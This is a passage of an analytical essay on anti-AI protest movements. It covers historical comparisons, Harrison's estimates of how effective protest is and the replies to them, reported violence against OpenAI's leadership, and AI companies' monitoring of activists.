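AI companies sell directly to the public, whereas almost nobody bought anything from Livermore and few people noticed when a museum stopped experimenting on cats. Callender wants Anthropic to warn roughly 250 million users that AI might kill them, and many of those users would presumably be annoyed to lose access to it. A halt to training new models would leave current ones in use, so campaigners can say they are asking people to give up only future improvements. That is a smaller sacrifice, but the distinction is hard to convey on a placard that says "stop AI".

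Governments have also begun to treat AI companies as strategic. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from American intelligence agencies to protect them from foreign spies. The British government kept Huntingdon open to protect an industry much less important to its security, so a government would probably help an AI company that protesters had driven into serious trouble.

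But a government that values the technology can also make it harder for a company to hold back. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, as Platformer reported. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) says the tension seems to have eased since, with Anthropic recruiting for "national security sales" to win back military contracts. If the Pentagon reacts that way to two restrictions, a company that stopped developing AI altogether might anger the government as well as disappoint investors.

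### Harrison's estimates and the replies

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked for earlier protests that had held back a technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread in the end. Harrison replied that individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies, while a few very rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison thought better comparisons would be technologies with similar money and politics behind them, or ones that people feared for similar reasons, such as nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and genetically modified crops.

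Harrison estimated that protest raised the probability of Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the probability of the arms treaties that followed by 5 to 15. The first version of the study defined influence differently, as 100% minus the probability that the change would have happened without protest. This treats whatever happened as having been certain to happen. If a policy had a 40% chance without protest and a 60% chance with it, protest added 20 points, but the original definition would give 60. Jobst Heitzig pointed out the mistake in a comment, and Harrison agreed and changed the definition.

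The corrected figures are still guesses. Harrison disclosed spending only two to five hours on each case, and had taken part in AI protests. The outcome is also vague, since Reagan never negotiated a freeze. Robert McFarlane's testimony suggests that the movement had some influence, but it gives no basis for choosing 20% over 10% or 50%. Harrison also looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so the list can't show how often protest fails. Because the freeze was a national campaign, even a precise estimate of its influence would reveal little about the effect of a picket at a laboratory.

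Mikhail Samin made a more basic objection in the comments. He argued that no industry in Harrison's cases had been willing to spend potentially tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers had not seen any of the technologies as uniquely important to competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. Harrison replied that German energy companies had lost even though they stood to gain about €73 billion from keeping nuclear plants open longer, and that Reagan's own security advisers had resisted arms control. But he agreed that AI might be more strategically important than any of the examples.

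Events since 2023 mostly favour Samin on this point. Harrison put Anthropic's value at about $5 billion, and three years later the company held the largest initial public offering in history. There are also now reports, absent in 2023, that AI companies have had to recruit spies to keep other spies out. But Harrison thought that broad coalitions succeed more often, and the movement is broader than it was. Labour unions helped to launch Irreplaceable, and AI researchers were among those protesting at Anthropic on the day of the offering (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

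In a study of Europe's protests against genetically modified crops, Harrison doubted that campaigns aimed directly at AI companies would stop those companies, because AI developers cared less about short-term profit than seed companies did. Anthropic may care more now that it has public shareholders. But those shareholders will mostly want it to sell more AI, so they would help protesters only if customers began to leave. Pressure on banks and insurers looks even less promising. They dropped Huntingdon because it was a small client that brought them a lot of trouble, but Anthropic is valuable enough that any bank would tolerate pickets to keep it as a client.

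### How AI protesters mix danger and wrongdoing

AI protesters usually base their moral accusation on a danger. They argue that the company's work might kill everyone, that nobody agreed to take that risk, and that the company therefore has no right to continue. Safety measures would not settle the complaint about consent, which is probably why Callender also wants a warning printed on Anthropic's products.

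Other accusations have little to do with the size of the risk. At OpenAI in March 2026, protesters chanted against a "robot war" and a surveillance state, which they would presumably oppose even if the technology worked perfectly. At Anthropic in November, one protester accused the company of breaking a promise, with a sign that read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier".

The mixture can leave it unclear what would satisfy the protesters. Tadepalli recalls a speaker at the November protest who shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took back the microphone to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Davis reported that Callender's demands include ending both recursive self-improvement and all AI training and development. A company could conceivably agree to end recursive self-improvement and remain in business.

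Tadepalli thought the protest was far too friendly to Anthropic. Signs full of inside jokes and appeals to the company's conscience made it look like a "family squabble", and a reporter would not have guessed that anyone's life was at stake. Tadepalli had helped organise a graduate student strike at the University of California in 2022. Many of the strikers liked their own professors, and Tadepalli remembered that the professors understood and argued that sympathetic AI staff would too. That may be too hopeful, because the students wanted the university to treat them better, while AI protesters want employees to give up the project they work on. However, the experiments that found a backlash against extreme protest mostly tested disruption and harm, so their results may not apply to blunt language.

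AI protesters have no photograph of the catastrophe they fear, and one taken afterwards would come too late to help prevent it. Their closest substitute is a picture of a hunger striker beside a sign counting the days, which shows how strongly one person feels but nothing about AI. Harrison's study of genetically modified crops suggests that a movement can win public support without a disaster to point to. European opinion turned sharply against the crops between 1996 and 1999, after unrelated alarms such as mad cow disease, although the crops had caused no disaster. Campaigners talked less about risk than about injustice and companies like Monsanto. Samin worried that AI activists who copied them would make claims that officials knew to be wrong, and wanted the activists to direct officials to what scientists say about the danger.

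In September 2026, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that 52% of Americans worry about AI. Amodei acknowledged the public's negative view that summer but denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. The American Prospect reported that he blamed a "crisis of trust", in which people suspect companies and governments of finding "some new way to screw them over". If he is right, much of the hostility has little to do with extinction. Protesters could still draw on it, but people who distrust technology companies may want lower electricity bills or secure jobs more than they want a treaty. People can also worry about AI without making it a priority. In 2023 most Americans told pollsters that they would support a pause of some kind, but fewer than 1 in 200 called AI the most important political issue.

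### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and Stop AI says it removed Kirchner from the group in 2025.

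Before dawn on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate alight but hurting nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say that less than an hour after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. They also say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that, according to a federal complaint, he had written about "our impending extinction".

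Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, and to nine other state charges. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to The Next Web (2026), and he faces separate federal charges. His lawyer has called the case "a property crime at best" and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying in June to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had asked his hotel for a late checkout. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not seeking this for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's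 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

A firebomb at a private house and a list of home addresses recall the attacks on researchers in California, but the Huntingdon campaign itself published addresses and celebrated attacks, and nothing comparable has come to light about the AI protest groups. Both PauseAI and Stop AI say that Moreno-Gama was never a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and the group says that none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators told him it would, and he stopped posting. That rule is stricter than most animal rights militants had, but a group can enforce it only on people who want to keep taking part.

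Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who is critical of both groups, told Goldman that people who keep insisting that extinction is imminent should not be surprised when an anxious young follower turns to violence. She may be right that such beliefs can push an unstable person towards violence, but thousands of people hold them and have hurt nobody, and Pho found the movement much less open to drastic measures than its apocalyptic talk suggests. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating campaigners for regulation like people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

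The American law against animal enterprise terrorism does not protect AI companies, but prosecutors in San Francisco have not needed a similar law because ordinary charges already carry a life sentence. Courts have also used their ordinary powers against peaceful protesters accused of breaking the law. In December 2025, Guido Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

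### Watching the protesters

Anthropic is building a system to monitor activists, according to Boguslaw's investigation for The American Prospect, which drew on job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials at the company. Its security teams monitor protests near its property and activists who come near its executives. They also try to predict incidents, and sometimes report people to the police before any crime. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Private firms sell similar services. The American Prospect (2026) reported that one of them, Liferaft, has tracked hostility towards AI companies for months and warned of a shift from personal frustration to "coordinated rhetoric".

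After the attack on Altman's house, an AI company would be negligent not to watch for threats. But lawful protest marches also involve coordinated rhetoric. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* feared that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel pressure to report people the police have no reason to pursue.

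*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists also want the government to designate AI as "critical infrastructure", which would help companies and federal agencies share information about American citizens. Britain gave its animal laboratories a similar label, which made it a crime to disrupt their work, whereas the American proposal would mainly affect surveillance.

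Monitoring by AI companies could deter lawful protesters, as heavy policing did in the Huntingdon dispute, and might cut protesters off from the employees most willing to listen. An AI researcher who knows that the security team is tracking a protest group may hesitate to have lunch with a friend who belongs to it, much as some Livermore scientists avoided peace meetings.
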